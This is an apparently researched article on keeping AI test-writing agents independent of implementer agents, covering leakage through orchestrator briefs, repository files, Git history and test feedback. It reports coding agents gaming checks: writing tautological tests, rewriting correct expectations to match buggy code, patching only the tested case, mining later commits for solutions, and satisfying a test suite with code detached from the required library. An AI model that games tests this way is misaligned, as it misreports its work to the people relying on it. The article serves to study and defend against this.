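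A Thoughtworks technologist tried test-driven development inside a single agent's loop in 2026 and described the results in *TDD inside the agent loop*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote small business programs and was told to use test-driven development for some of them. Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the programs and their tests without knowing how Sonnet had produced them. Three of the five batches of comparisons reused the same two programs written without test-driven development, so the experiment covered 18 programs in total. Ten were test-driven, and two others had their tests written first but weren't built in small steps.

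Opus tended to rank the test-driven programs slightly lower. On the medium-sized task, four test-driven suites had mutation scores of 77.3, 81.0, 81.1 and 90.2 per cent, and the two suites written without the method scored 84.2 and 89.6 per cent. The test-driven runs used about 3 to 8.5 times as many tokens (the units of text providers charge for), although many of these came from rereading the same conversation, which is cheap.

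Some of the tests written first could not have found any bug. They ran the program twice, once for the expected answer and once for the actual answer, and compared the two. In the shop, such a test would check that `shipping_fee(100)` equals `shipping_fee(100)`. An agent can write this before the function exists, so neither writing tests first nor an information barrier prevents it. In another test-driven run, the program added a headcount to a total in dollars, and one of its tests required the wrong total.

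The order of the work was also hard to enforce. Some agents skipped watching a new test fail, or wrote more code than the current test needed, so the next test passed immediately. The author points out that a failing test proves little unless someone checks why it failed. For instance, a test for the shipping fee may fail because of a misspelled function name, and the agent may take the failure as confirmation that the test works.

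The experiment used too few programs to show that test-driven development makes tests worse. The mutation scores are also a poor measure of leakage, since a test that copies buggy behavior can raise them. But the experiment does show that writing tests first does not guarantee independent tests. All the runs used a single agent, so we don't know whether separate subagents would have done better.

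### The orchestrator as a relay

How well separate subagents are isolated depends on the messages passed between them. In the workflow from alexop.dev, the implementer returns a summary of its work to the orchestrator after each feature, and the orchestrator then writes the test writer's brief for the next one. For the first brief, the orchestrator may have only the user's requirements, but for the second it also has information about how the implementer interpreted the first feature.

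Suppose the shop's implementer reports that free shipping now works for orders above 100 euros. The orchestrator starts a tester with a fresh context and writes: "Test the function `shipping_fee`. Free shipping applies above 100 euros, and all other orders cost 5 euros." The tester never opens the source file. From this brief, it correctly concludes that shipping for an order of exactly 100 euros costs 5 euros, and it writes a test that the faulty program passes. Anyone who inspects the tester's conversation will find no code in it and may assume the tests are independent.

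The earlier definition of independence also covers this case. Write B for the brief, and suppose that the tester sees nothing else. Then

Pr(T | S, P) = Σ Pr(T | B) · Pr(B | S, P),

where the sum runs over all the briefs the orchestrator might write. The program P can affect the tests T only by changing the brief. If the brief does not depend on the program, neither do the tests, and an orchestrator that copies the specification S word for word guarantees this.

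The formula also suggests a way to check for leakage without tests. One can run the orchestrator many times with the faulty program and many times with the corrected one, and count how often the brief contains "above 100". If the phrase appears equally often in both groups, the orchestrator is paraphrasing "100 euros or more" carelessly, which is still a mistake but doesn't leak information about the program.

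A brief can mislead the tester even if every statement in it is true. For example, an implementer that forgot the shipping surcharge for islands will not mention islands in its report. If the orchestrator then asks for tests of orders below and above the free-shipping threshold, the tester has no reason to try an island address.

Long conversations create a similar problem without any delegation. When a conversation approaches the limit of what the model can read, Claude Code replaces earlier parts with a summary, a step called compaction. According to mikemason-ca.pages.dev, the summary preserves architectural decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details. An agent needs these to continue coding, but a tester should not have them. A summary may also record the implementer's guess as fact. For example, if the user wrote "100 euros or more" and the implementer coded "more than 100",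 the context after compaction may simply contain the sentence "orders above 100 euros ship free". If the user's original words are gone, the agent cannot notice the discrepancy.

When Konstantinou and colleagues also had models summarise the faulty program before testing it, detection was 15.5 points lower than with the description alone. These testers also had the code, so the result does not isolate the effect of the summary, but it gives no sign that summarising code filters out its errors. Zhao and colleagues obtained better tests from a docstring, but they asked the model to describe what the method should do and then withheld the code.

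Follow-up messages can also leak information from the implementer to the tester. Suppose the tester has read the real specification and expects a shipping fee of 0 at 100 euros. The test fails, and the orchestrator, relying on the implementer's account, replies that free shipping only starts above 100 and asks for a correction. According to Anthropic's documentation, a subagent treats messages from the agent that launched it, including mid-task corrections, as normal task direction. The tester may then replace the correct expected output with the buggy one, even though its context initially contained nothing from the implementer.

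### Passing on the original specification

The orchestrator can avoid most of this leakage by giving the tester the specification unchanged. The brief then needs only the specification or its location, the function's name and arguments, and a place to save the tests. If the specification is ambiguous, the tester may ask about the ambiguity or resolve it differently from the implementer. With a free-form brief, the orchestrator may pass on the implementer's interpretation without anyone noticing.

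In Claude Code, naming the tester in a request does not pass the user's message directly to it. Anthropic notes that the full message still goes to Claude, which writes the subagent's prompt based on it. The user can save the specification in a file before coding begins and ask that the tester read it, or paste the specification into a separate session. A program can also act as the orchestrator and insert the same text into both agents' prompts, without the paraphrasing a language model might introduce.

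A free-form brief can be much shorter than the specification and can include things the user mentioned only later in the conversation, but the tester cannot tell which sentences come from the user and which come from the code. An orchestrator can keep much of the benefit by quoting the user's later messages instead of describing them in its own words.

Some loss of detail may be tolerable. Konstantinou and colleagues repeated their experiment on MBPP using three kinds of weakened task descriptions, such as ones with vaguer wording. Tests written from these descriptions still detected, on average, 10.6 to 14.0 points more bugs than tests written with a full description and the faulty code. A description that is vague about the free-shipping limit may therefore do less harm than one that states it precisely but wrongly. However, MBPP exercises are simple enough for a model to guess much of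 what is missing, but it could not guess a shop's prices.

### The case for sharing the full context

Some developers of coding agents have argued for the opposite policy. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, wrote in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025) that agents should share their complete histories and that developers should rule out most designs in which agents don't share them. In his example, one subagent builds the background for a copy of Flappy Bird and another builds the bird. The background looks like Super Mario Bros., the bird does not move as it should, and a third agent has to combine the two.

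Yan argues that every action contains implicit decisions, and that agents that cannot see each other's decisions will make conflicting ones. He finds that copying the original task to each subagent is not enough. By the time a real system divides the work, the user has usually sent several messages and the main agent has looked things up, so the original request is missing information that matters. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), an account of a session with Yan, compares passing context between agents to a game of telephone, in which important information gets lost.

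This is a good argument for agents that build parts of the same product, because the parts have to fit together. But conflicting assumptions between a tester and an implementer can be useful. If one reads a rule as "above 100" and the other as "100 or more", a test fails and someone can look up the rule. If they share their histories, they are more likely to agree on the wrong rule, and then the test passes.

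Such conflicts also create work, because some failures come from a mistaken tester, as in the experiment by Sion and April, and someone has to settle these cases by going back to the specification or the user. If the implementer settles them, it will usually favor its own interpretation.

Yan (2026) later adopted a similar distinction in *Multi-Agents*. He still recommends that a single agent make all the code changes, but reports that review works best when the coding agent and the reviewer share no context beforehand. Cognition's reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each pull request that Devin writes, about 58 per cent of them severe. Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that shares Devin's context, so these results show that the review is useful but not that the clean context is the reason.

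Yan offers two explanations for the benefit. A reviewer without the user's instructions can question a choice that they encouraged, such as an insecure design. It also works with a much shorter context, and models tend to overlook details in long ones. Both explanations concern a reviewer that reads the code and may not know the specification. A tester needs the specification and may be better off without the code, so Yan's experience supports withholding the implementer's conversation but provides little evidence on whether to withhold its code.

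Willison (2026), in *Changes to Subagents*, is sceptical of dividing work among many specialised agents. He thinks subagents are valuable mainly because they save space in the main agent's context, and that the main agent can review its own output if it has enough space left. Song's results are consistent with this view, since a single review in the old session did about as well as one in a fresh session. But those results do not cover writing tests from a specification, where a fresh tester can work without seeing the code.

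Yan's original concern about missing information still applies to testers. Yan reports that a managing agent tends to write instructions as if the agents it starts had the same context. It might tell a tester to "test the free-shipping rule as agreed", although the tester has been given neither the agreement nor the specification. The tester will then look for the rule elsewhere, and the easiest place to find it is the source file containing `total > 100`.

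## Repository files, commit messages and version history

A tester can start in a fresh context, receive the specification word for word and still learn what the implementer did, because the two agents usually work in the same repository. The tester has to search the repository to find out which module contains `shipping_fee`, how the project runs its tests and how other tests create an order. The files with this information also contain the implementer's decisions, so after a few searches the tester may know nearly as much as if it had read the implementer's conversation.

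An agent can also search old versions of the files. Most projects use Git, which stores each saved set of changes as a commit with a message describing it. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (2026) examined how Claude Code traces a bug back to the commit that introduced it. In 234 of 237 runs, the agent's first Git command listed earlier commits, and the agent usually then opened individual ones. Tracing a bug requires the history, so these figures don't measure how often a tester would look there. A tester may also see some of the history without searching, because a fresh subagent in Claude Code starts with the recent commits in its context.

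### What the repository discloses

The table uses the shop example, in which the implementer wrote `total > 100` for the specification's "100 euros or more" and left out the surcharge for islands.

| Item | What a tester may need from it | What it can disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Source bodies | nothing, if the specification is complete | the condition `total > 100` and the absence of any branch for islands |
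| Signatures and types | the names and arguments to call | the implementer's reading, in a parameter such as `free_above=100` |
| Docstrings and comments | the purpose of a function | the wrong rule in plain words |
| Existing tests and fixtures | how to create an order | expected fees, and which cases the implementer considered |
| Generated documentation | an overview of the interface | the docstrings again, in another folder |
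| Build output | errors in the setup | compiled or bundled copies of the code |
| Coverage reports | which parts no test has run | the branches, and often the source itself |
| Persistent agent notes | commands and conventions | the implementer's guesses, recorded as facts |
| Commit messages | which parts changed recently | the implementer's summary of the rule |
| Diffs | nothing | the old and new code side by side |
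| Pull-request text | the original request, if someone quoted it | the implementer's account of its solution |
| Other branches | nothing | the implementer's code, even if nobody has merged it |

Implementation details can also reach the tester through files that are easy to overlook. A coverage report shows which lines the tests have run, and the usual HTML version includes the source code, so a tester asked to improve coverage may see the code even if the source folder is hidden. A fixture, which is data or an object that several tests share, can narrow the tests even if all its values are correct. If the implementer has added a fixture called `free_order` with a total of 150 euros, a tester that reuses it for the free-shipping rule may never test the 100-euro threshold.

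Agent notes have more authority than most files. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, describes guidance files such as `AGENTS.md`, in which developers record knowledge that an agent needs but could not easily find in the code. Developers usually commit these files to the repository. A tester benefits from a note on how to start the test database. But if the implementer adds the wrong rule, "orders above 100 euros ship free", later agents will take it as fact, just as they would after compaction.

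The same sentence can also reach a tester by several routes. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes a system in which one agent delegates work to others. Each worker commits its changes before it returns, and the commit's subject line becomes the title of the worker's entry in the system's memory. The delegating agent can inspect the commits with a read-only Git tool. This is a sensible way to track the work, but if the delegating agent also briefs a tester, the implementer's wording can reach that tester through the history, the memory and the brief, and the tester may mistake the repetition for confirmation.

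### Deleting the source body

Suppose the implementer has committed this function with the message "Add free shipping above 100":

```python
def shipping_fee(total):
    """Return the shipping fee in euros. Free above 100."""
    return 0 if total > 100 else 5
```

To isolate the tester, the user replaces the last line with a stub, a placeholder that only raises an error:

```python
def shipping_fee(total):
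    """Return the shipping fee in euros. Free above 100."""
    raise NotImplementedError
```

The faulty condition is gone, but the docstring and commit message still contain the wrong rule, which contradicts the specification. A tester that also has the specification may follow it and expect a fee of 0 at 100 euros, or may take "above 100" for a later clarification and expect 5. It may also avoid the disputed amount and test orders of 99 and 101 euros, for which both readings give the same fees. In that case all the expected values are right, the faulty program passes, and nobody who reads the tests will see that anything leaked.

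Zhao and colleagues gave testers a docstring, the buggy code, or neither. The testers did better with the docstring than with the buggy code. In all three cases, they could also see the method's signature and other parts of its class. The table shows the average number of tests per model that needed the bug in order to pass (misguided) or exposed it (effective).

| What described the method's behaviour | Misguided tests | Effective tests |
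|---|---|---|
| The buggy code | 137.7 | 104.2 |
| A docstring written from the buggy code | 113.0 | 186.8 |
| Neither | 64.4 | 95.4 |

The docstring led to far more misguided tests than no description did, partly because testers without a description were often guessing. Only 57 per cent of their tests passed on either version of the program, compared with 81 per cent of the tests written from the docstring. A description of behaviour makes tests more likely to match some version of the program, but that version may be the wrong one.

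The models wrote misguided tests much more often when the docstring repeated the bug. One of the researchers and an outside annotator read all 318 docstrings that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written with the stronger prompt, which asked it to look for mistakes first. The bug was preserved in 48 of them, and the model then wrote misguided tests for 24 of those 48 methods, compared with 19 of the other 270. For Qwen3-Coder-Plus, the counts were 23 of 66 and 17 of 252. Some of this gap probably comes from the methods themselves, since a bug that survives in the docstring is likely to be hard to recognise.

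A single clause in a docstring can determine whether the tester writes effective tests. One method in the study inserted text into a web page without escaping it, that is, without neutralising characters that a browser would treat as code. The basic docstring said that the text "should be properly escaped", which reads as the caller's responsibility, and the tester wrote three misguided tests and no effective ones. With the stronger prompt, the docstring made the method responsible for escaping, and the tester wrote five effective tests and no misguided ones.

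These testers had no specification, so the figures do not show how often a docstring overrides a clear specification. The figures may also be too favourable, because the model that wrote the docstrings was warned that the code might be buggy. An implementer that documents its own function treats the code as correct and will usually describe what the code does.

A wrong comment can mislead a model even when the code is visible. *CodeCrash* (2025) asked models to predict the output of programs, and misleading comments, printed messages and variable names lowered their accuracy. Larger and newer models were much more robust, so today's models may do better than those tested. It is still safer to remove comments and docstrings along with the body and replace them with the relevant sentence of the specification.

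### Commit messages and pull-request descriptions

A commit message is usually only a sentence or two, but it can determine what a model tests. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Regression Test Generation*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2025) had a model write test inputs for 72 commits to eight programs, including a JavaScript interpreter and a library for reading XML files. Most runs used GPT-4o, which is now outdated. The model performed well even when it received the commit message without the changed code. For instance, if the message described a change to floating-point numbers, the model wrote JavaScript programs that used them. Messages that only cited an issue number were much less useful. When the researchers added an average of 17 words to messages that had not worked, the model found significantly more bugs.

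In that experiment, the message helped the model. An automatic checker detected memory errors, which are faults however the message is read, so the model only had to find an input that triggered one. A tester of the shop's shipping fee must also decide what the right fee is. The message "Add free shipping above 100" points the tester to the right amount to test but gives the wrong fee for it. Like the orchestrator's brief described earlier, it also leaves out islands.

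Descriptions can influence reviewers as well. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether files contained a security vulnerability, changing only what the prompt claimed about the file. When the prompt asserted that a specific kind of vulnerability was absent, GPT-4o mini's detection rate on vulnerable files fell from 97.2 to 3.6 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 95.7 to 88.8 per cent. These rates need some caution, because with a neutral prompt GPT-4o mini also reported a vulnerability in nearly 97 per cent of the files that developers had already fixed. It could barely tell vulnerable files from fixed ones, and the claim mostly switched its usual answer from yes to no. Opus 4.5 changed its answers less often but also reported a vulnerability in 88 per cent of the fixed files.

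The claims in this experiment were in the prompt, which a model may trust more than a commit message. In a second experiment, the same researchers gave real review tools pull requests with deliberately misleading descriptions. Generic reassurances did not work and sometimes aroused suspicion, but more elaborate descriptions got vulnerable changes approved. Removing the descriptions restored detection in all affected cases. An implementer that misreads a specification is not trying to deceive, so its messages may be less persuasive, but a reviewer also has less reason to doubt them.

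Comparing tests written with a correct commit message to tests written with an incorrect one for the same program would directly measure leakage through commit messages. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Alexopoulos and colleagues made this comparison. Until someone does, the case for hiding the messages is that they can influence a tester and that a tester with the specification seldom needs them.

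### Existing code as a template

Even when everything about `shipping_fee` is hidden, agents can still see the rest of the repository, and they imitate what they find there. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) studied this for production code in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 write web applications for 96 tasks, in a repository that was either empty or contained up to five finished applications. The new application did not depend on the existing ones. An attempt succeeded if it passed all functional and security tests. Compared with the empty repository, insecure existing applications lowered the success rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

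The effect was much larger when the agents needed the surrounding code. In 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects, the agents filled in a missing piece of a function, and the researchers made similar code elsewhere in the project either secure or insecure. The average success rate across five models was 35.4 percentage points lower with the insecure version. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 91 to 42 per cent. These projects had no neutral version, so the gap combines the harm from bad examples with the benefit of good ones.

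Telling the agents to be careful with existing code reduced the propagation but did not stop it. Telling them to follow the existing style made it worse, raising GLM 5.3's loss in the web tasks from 4.5 to 9 points. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review the vulnerable code they had written, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9 per cent of cases. When asked to explain the code, they attributed it to another place in the repository in 76.5 per cent of cases, although a model's account of its own reasons is not always reliable.

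None of these agents wrote tests, so the numbers do not apply to testers. They do show that repository context strongly influences what agents write, even when it is irrelevant to the task. A tester opens neighbouring tests to learn the project's conventions, and it may also copy their weaknesses. If the tests for the shop's discount code check only that a result exists, the new tests for shipping may do the same.

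### What separate worktrees share

Developers who run several agents at once often give each its own worktree, an additional working directory attached to the same Git repository. Each worktree has its own copy of the files and can have a different branch checked out. The implementer's uncommitted edits therefore do not appear in the tester's directory, and the two agents cannot overwrite each other's work.

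Worktrees prevent interference between agents but don't stop one from reading what the other has written. They share the object store, the database in which Git keeps every committed version of every file, as well as branches, tags and stashes (changes set aside for later). As soon as the implementer commits its function to a branch called `shipping`, the tester can print it from its own directory with `git show shipping:fees.py` and read the commit message with `git log --all`. The tester can usually read uncommitted files too, since both directories are normally on the same disk and `git worktree list` prints their paths.

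The rules of *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of coding agents, illustrate how many copies a repository can have. Agents may use Git only to check the state of the current files and compare them with the last commit. They may not list or open other commits, look inside Git's own folder, or consult stashes and other checkouts. They also may not read the project from installed packages, package caches or source archives, which may contain the same code. A user who creates a clean directory for the tester can easily forget that the implementer has installed the shop's package on the same machine. These rules are only instructions, and a later section covers the sandboxes and permissions that can enforce them.

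Agents sometimes search a repository's version history while working on a task. In an example from *The Verification Horizon* (2026), an agent fixing a bug searched the history for the number of an earlier pull request. If the history includes later commits, such a search can turn up the finished solution. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that these later commits can account for a substantial part of measured scores on SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks.

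### Choosing what the tester can see

One can prepare a directory without the files the tester should avoid, instead of telling the tester to avoid them. The directory might hold the project as it was before the change, the current files without any history, or the current files with stubs in place of the function bodies, and each option removes different information.

| | Checkout from before the change | Current files without history | Current files with stubbed bodies |
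|---|---|---|---|
| Implementer's code | absent from the files | present | absent where stubbed |
| Its docstrings and comments | absent from the files | present | present unless removed as well |
| Its commit messages and branches | present if the checkout shares the repository | absent | present unless the history is removed as well |
| Its tests and fixtures | absent from the files | present | present unless removed as well |
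| Names and arguments of new functions | absent | present | present |

A checkout from before the change works best for new features, because no file in it can depend on the new code. The orchestrator has to supply the new function's name and arguments, preferably from a design settled before the implementer started. When the change is to existing behaviour, the old version can mislead the tester. If the shop used to charge 5 euros for every order, the old tests will still require that fee for a 150-euro order, so the brief has to make clear that the specification takes precedence.

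The command `git archive` exports the files of one commit without the repository, which leaves out the commit messages and branches. A shallow clone made with `git clone --depth 1` removes less, because it keeps the latest commit and its message, along with the address from which an agent can fetch the rest. Git also ignores the depth limit when the source is an ordinary local path. Both methods leave the current code in the files. Konstantinou and colleagues found that the code alone accounted for nearly all of the loss in bug detection, so removing only the history probably achieves little.

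Stubbing the bodies removes the code and keeps the interface, but someone still has to find every other place that contains the rule. In the shop, the checkout page may show the text "Spend more than 100 euros for free shipping", and a settings file may define `FREE_ABOVE = 100`, both of which remain after `shipping_fee` is stubbed. Also, if the tester runs its tests against a stub, it can only see them fail. The tester could instead run the real program without reading its code, but that has its own risks, which a later section discusses.

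The earlier definition of independence suggests a cheap way to compare these views. Write V(P) for everything the tester can read after the implementer has produced the program P. If two programs P and P′ give V(P) = V(P′), the tester receives the same input in both cases, and so

Pr(T | S, P) = Pr(T | S, P′).

One can therefore prepare the view from both the faulty program and a corrected one, with the docstring and commit message changed to match, and diff the two directories. For the stub above, the diff would show the line "Free above 100". This takes seconds, whereas running the tester a hundred times on each version is slow and expensive. A difference shows where to look, though it does not prove that the tests will change. If the directories are identical, no information about which of the two programs was used can have leaked through the files.

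The views also work well together. For example, one can export the repository from before the change, which leaves out the implementer's code and its history, and then add the new function's signature by hand.

### What it costs to hide the code

A tester that cannot see the code may write worse tests because it has less information. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents under two such restrictions in *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*. Their benchmark, Req2Test-Bench, draws on eight open-source projects, including online shops, a library for Word documents and a petitions website, written in five programming languages. The developers had written requirements as short scenarios, with steps describing the initial situation, the action and the expected outcome. An agent had to write the test code that carries out and checks these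 steps. The benchmark contains 5,086 scenarios, many with nearly identical tests, and the researchers evaluated 2,051.

In the target-hidden view, stubs replaced the code that implemented the required behaviour, and the agent could read the rest of the production code. In the all-hidden view, stubs replaced all the production code. Both views kept function declarations and the test suite's shared fixtures and test data, but left out the developers' test code for all scenarios. The agents also received a list of the functions that the developers' test called directly to perform the action and check the outcome. They could run commands in a sandbox, where any call to the hidden code failed.

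The researchers then ran each test on the complete program. If a test passed, they also ran it on mutants to check whether it could find faults. They called a test kill-complete if it passed on the correct program and rejected every mutant that the developers' own test rejected, about 121 on average. The table gives the results for the five configurations with high reasoning effort, averaged over the eight projects.

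| Agent and model | Passing, target hidden | Passing, all hidden | Kill-complete, target hidden | Kill-complete, all hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.8% | 75.4% | 33.8% | 33.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.9% | 78.4% | 35.9% | 34.8% |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80.5% | 73.7% | 34.4% | 30.7% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-6 Sol | 73.5% | 65.3% | 31.3% | 29.1% |
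| Codex CLI, GPT-6 Luna | 66.2% | 57.1% | 28.3% | 27.8% |

Hiding the surrounding code as well lowered the share of passing tests by 2.5 to 9.1 percentage points, but the share of kill-complete tests by only 0.1 to 3.7 points. In three of the five configurations, the drop in kill-complete tests was indistinguishable from zero. Three further configurations without extended reasoning did worse in both views, with at most 57.6 per cent of tests passing.

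The failures help to explain why the two losses differ. When agents could not see the surrounding code, their tests more often called functions in ways they do not accept, for example by requesting an operation that a class does not support. In a sample of failed attempts by Codex CLI with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, such errors accounted for 34 per cent of failures when everything was hidden and 13 per cent when only the target was. The surrounding code therefore mainly helped the agents get a test running and seldom helped them decide what to check.

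No view showed the target code, so the study measures the loss caused by a wider barrier, not contamination. It does not show how many tests would have copied a bug from the target, or how many would have improved, if the agent had been able to read it. The programs were also the projects' real, working versions, so a test that copied the surrounding code's behaviour would normally have been right.

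Nearly all agents produced far more passing tests than kill-complete ones, whichever view they had. A test that misses even one required mutant is not kill-complete, and passing tests from Codex CLI with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rejected 91 per cent of the required mutants on average. But even when Qi and colleagues lowered the threshold to 95 per cent, the success rate with the target hidden was only 53.9 per cent. Of this configuration's passing but incomplete tests, 77.9 per cent ran at least one faulty line and still passed, so they reached the fault without checking its effect.

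Language-model judges and the researchers examined 200 passing but incomplete tests. In 120 of them, the agent could have found the missing information in its own workspace, for example in a fixture. In one case from the Word library, the developers' test loaded a style from a prepared document, while GPT-6 Sol's test created the style directly and caught only 10 of the 110 mutants that the developers' test caught. On 231 scenarios from two projects, a paragraph telling agents to use the project's own fixtures and helpers raised the share of kill-complete tests by 6.1 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model.

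Clearer requirements also helped. In 17 scenarios, the requirement named only a few fields of a server's response, so one of the researchers rewrote it to say that the whole response had to match. The number of kill-complete tests GPT-6 Luna wrote then rose from 2 to 14. The researcher knew what the developers' test checked, and an ordinary author might not have thought of the same clarification, but the tester didn't need production code to benefit from it.

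There are reasons for caution about the exact figures. Each scenario had a single developer-written test as its standard, and a test that falls short of that standard may still be a fair reading of the requirement. When the researchers repeated the attempts for five configurations, up to 24 per cent of the individual pass results changed, although the overall rates moved by at most 4.5 points. The projects are public, so models may have seen their code or tests during training. The researchers checked the agents' records for access to files derived from the developers' tests, and repeated the affected runs in a stricter sandbox.

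The advice to use fixtures needs adjusting when the tester works alongside an implementer. In Req2Test-Bench, the fixtures belonged to established projects with working code. In the shop, the implementer may have written the fixtures an hour earlier, with the order of 150 euros as the only example of free shipping. A tester can avoid that risk by using the fixtures from before the change and creating its own order of exactly 100 euros.

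## What test results reveal to the implementer

Information also leaks from the tester to the implementer, even when the implementer cannot open the test files, because every test result reveals something about what the tests check. One result reveals little, but a coding agent may run the tests a hundred times during a task, and it tends to keep the changes that turn a failure into a pass.

Suppose a failing test reports that shipping an order to Crete should cost 12 euros, not 5. An implementer that forgot the island fee could add a rule for islands or a condition for Crete alone. Both changes make the test pass, but with the second, a customer on Rhodes still pays 5 euros.

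The evaluation gap measures how far the visible results overstate the quality of the program. It compares visible tests, which the implementer can read or run, with hidden tests that come from the same specification:

evaluation gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests.

If the shop's program passes all ten visible tests and eight of ten hidden ones, the gap is 20 percentage points. Some researchers measure the gap this way, using the share of individual tests passed. Sion and April instead use the probability that a program passes a whole suite, so the shop's program would count as failing the hidden suite. The two kinds of figure are not comparable. On either definition, the gap is a sign of fitting only if the hidden tests are about as hard as the visible ones, since an unfinished program will also do worse on harder tests.

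### From test source to a single verdict

How easily an implementer can fit its code to the tests depends on what it receives after a failure. The table lists the usual forms of feedback, starting with the one that reveals the most. The shop's program contains the faulty `total > 100`, and one of 40 tests fails.

| Feedback | What the implementer sees | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Test source | `assert shipping_fee(100) == 0` and the other 39 tests | every input and expected value, including those of passing tests |
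| Failure log with expected value | "`shipping_fee(100)`: expected 0, got 5" | the failing input and the right answer |
| Counterexample | an order of 100 euros, charged 5 | the failing input, and that 5 is wrong |
| Names of failing tests | `free_shipping_at_exactly_100` | whatever the name contains |
| Count of failures | "1 of 40 tests failed" | how close the program is to passing |
| Single verdict | "suite failed" | that at least one test fails |

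This order is approximate because it depends on the wording. The name `free_shipping_at_exactly_100` reveals both the boundary and the correct result, which is more than the counterexample reveals. The message "Suite failed" reveals neither. With a neutral name such as `test_17`, the implementer can recognise the same failure in the next round but does not learn what the test checks. A counterexample can also reveal the correct result indirectly. The shop has only two fees for mainland addresses, so if 5 euros is wrong, the fee must be 0.

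Many test runners print the names of passing tests as well as failing ones, so the implementer can see from the full list what the suite doesn't test. If no test name mentions islands, an implementer working from the list has no reason to write the rule for them, even though the specification requires it.

### How much information the results can carry

If test results contain only pass/fail verdicts, without names or messages, the number of possible outcomes limits how much information they can disclose. Suppose the implementer runs m tests k times. If it sees a separate verdict for each test, there are 2^m possible outcomes per round and 2^(mk) over k rounds, so the results carry at most m × k bits. If it sees only one overall verdict per round, they carry at most k bits.

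With a suite of 222 tests, a separate verdict for each test gives the implementer up to 222 bits per round, while a single verdict for the whole suite gives at most one. Over 114 rounds, the limits are 25,308 bits and 114 bits. Reporting only the number of failures gives just under 8 bits per round, or about 890 in total. The real amounts are smaller, because most tests give the same verdict from one round to the next. If the work ends at the first pass, the single verdicts carry less than 7 bits in total, because the suite either passes in one of the 114 rounds or never does, which makes only 115 possible histories.

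A hidden suite can therefore remain a useful check after the implementer has received many single verdicts. If the 222 tests are a random sample of all the tests one could derive from the specification, a program that fails 5 per cent of those possible tests passes the whole suite with probability 0.95^222, or about 1 in 88,000. An implementer that learns only that its program failed the suite cannot tell which cases to patch, so its next program does not depend on which tests are in the sample. Even after 114 attempts, the chance that at least one program with this error rate has passed is at most 114 times as high, or about 1 in 770. This calculation no longer holds if the implementer sees a separate verdict and an informative name for each test, because it can then fix exactly the cases in the suite and leave the others wrong. Real suites are not random samples, so the numbers only illustrate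 the principle.

Test names and messages raise these limits. At eight bits per character, the 28 characters of `free_shipping_at_exactly_100` could carry up to 224 bits, about as much as one round of verdicts on 222 tests. Ordinary English carries far less per character, and the number of bits is a poor measure of how useful they are. A few bits in this name are enough to reveal the boundary at 100, while thousands of bits about tests that always pass are almost useless to the implementer.

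Machine learning has a similar problem when people repeatedly check their models against the same held-out data. In 2015, two papers on adaptive data analysis proposed ways to limit the feedback. *The Reusable Holdout*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, describes a method that returns the training result if it roughly agrees with the held-out result, and otherwise returns the held-out result with random noise added. *The Ladder*, by Blum and Hardt, describes a method for competition leaderboards that shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. Both methods keep the held-out data useful for longer because each answer reveals less about the data. Their mathematical guarantees assume randomly sampled data and do not carry over directly to tests chosen by hand.

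### An experiment with 222 tests

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) studied agents that could run a test suite but not read it. The agents had to rebuild a data table from Microsoft's Fluent UI, a collection of components for web pages. The original uses the React framework, and the new version had to reproduce its behaviour as a reusable component library in another framework, Angular. The agents could read the original source code, about 5,800 lines, which served as the specification.

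The suite consisted of 222 tests that operated the table in a browser, for example by sorting a column or dragging its edge. A library has no page of its own, so the tests ran on a demo application that was supposed to use the library. After each run, the agent saw the name of every test and whether it had passed. (Ma and colleagues call the suite hidden because the agents could not read its source, but by the definition above it was visible to any agent that could run it.)

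The agents worked under three conditions. In the first, they had no access to the tests and were told to check their own work. In the second, they could run the tests, and the instructions described the suite as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, the instructions dropped that warning and told the agents to read the names of failing tests, fix the corresponding components and run the suite again. All three conditions used the same task description, which required reusable building blocks and not a single large demo. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both running in GitHub's Copilot CLI, each made three attempts per condition.

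The researchers also checked whether the demo used the library. They looked at four functions: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. They counted a function as detached if its working code was only in the demo, either because the library had none or because the demo did not use the library's version. The table lists the three attempts in order.

| | No tests | Tests, with warning | Tests, without warning |
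|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, tests passed | 177, 165, 189 | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 222, 222 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detached functions | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5, tests passed | 148, 166, 173 | 221, 222, 161 | 222, 221, 221 |
| GPT-5.5, detached functions | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0 | 3, 4, 3 |

Agents that ran the tests got nearly all the tested behaviour right, while those without them missed 33 to 74 of the 222 checks. But in 7 of the 11 attempts that used the tests, at least one of the four functions worked only in the demo. The GPT-5.5 attempt that scored 161 had the suite but never ran it, and it produced a genuine but incomplete library like those in the first condition.

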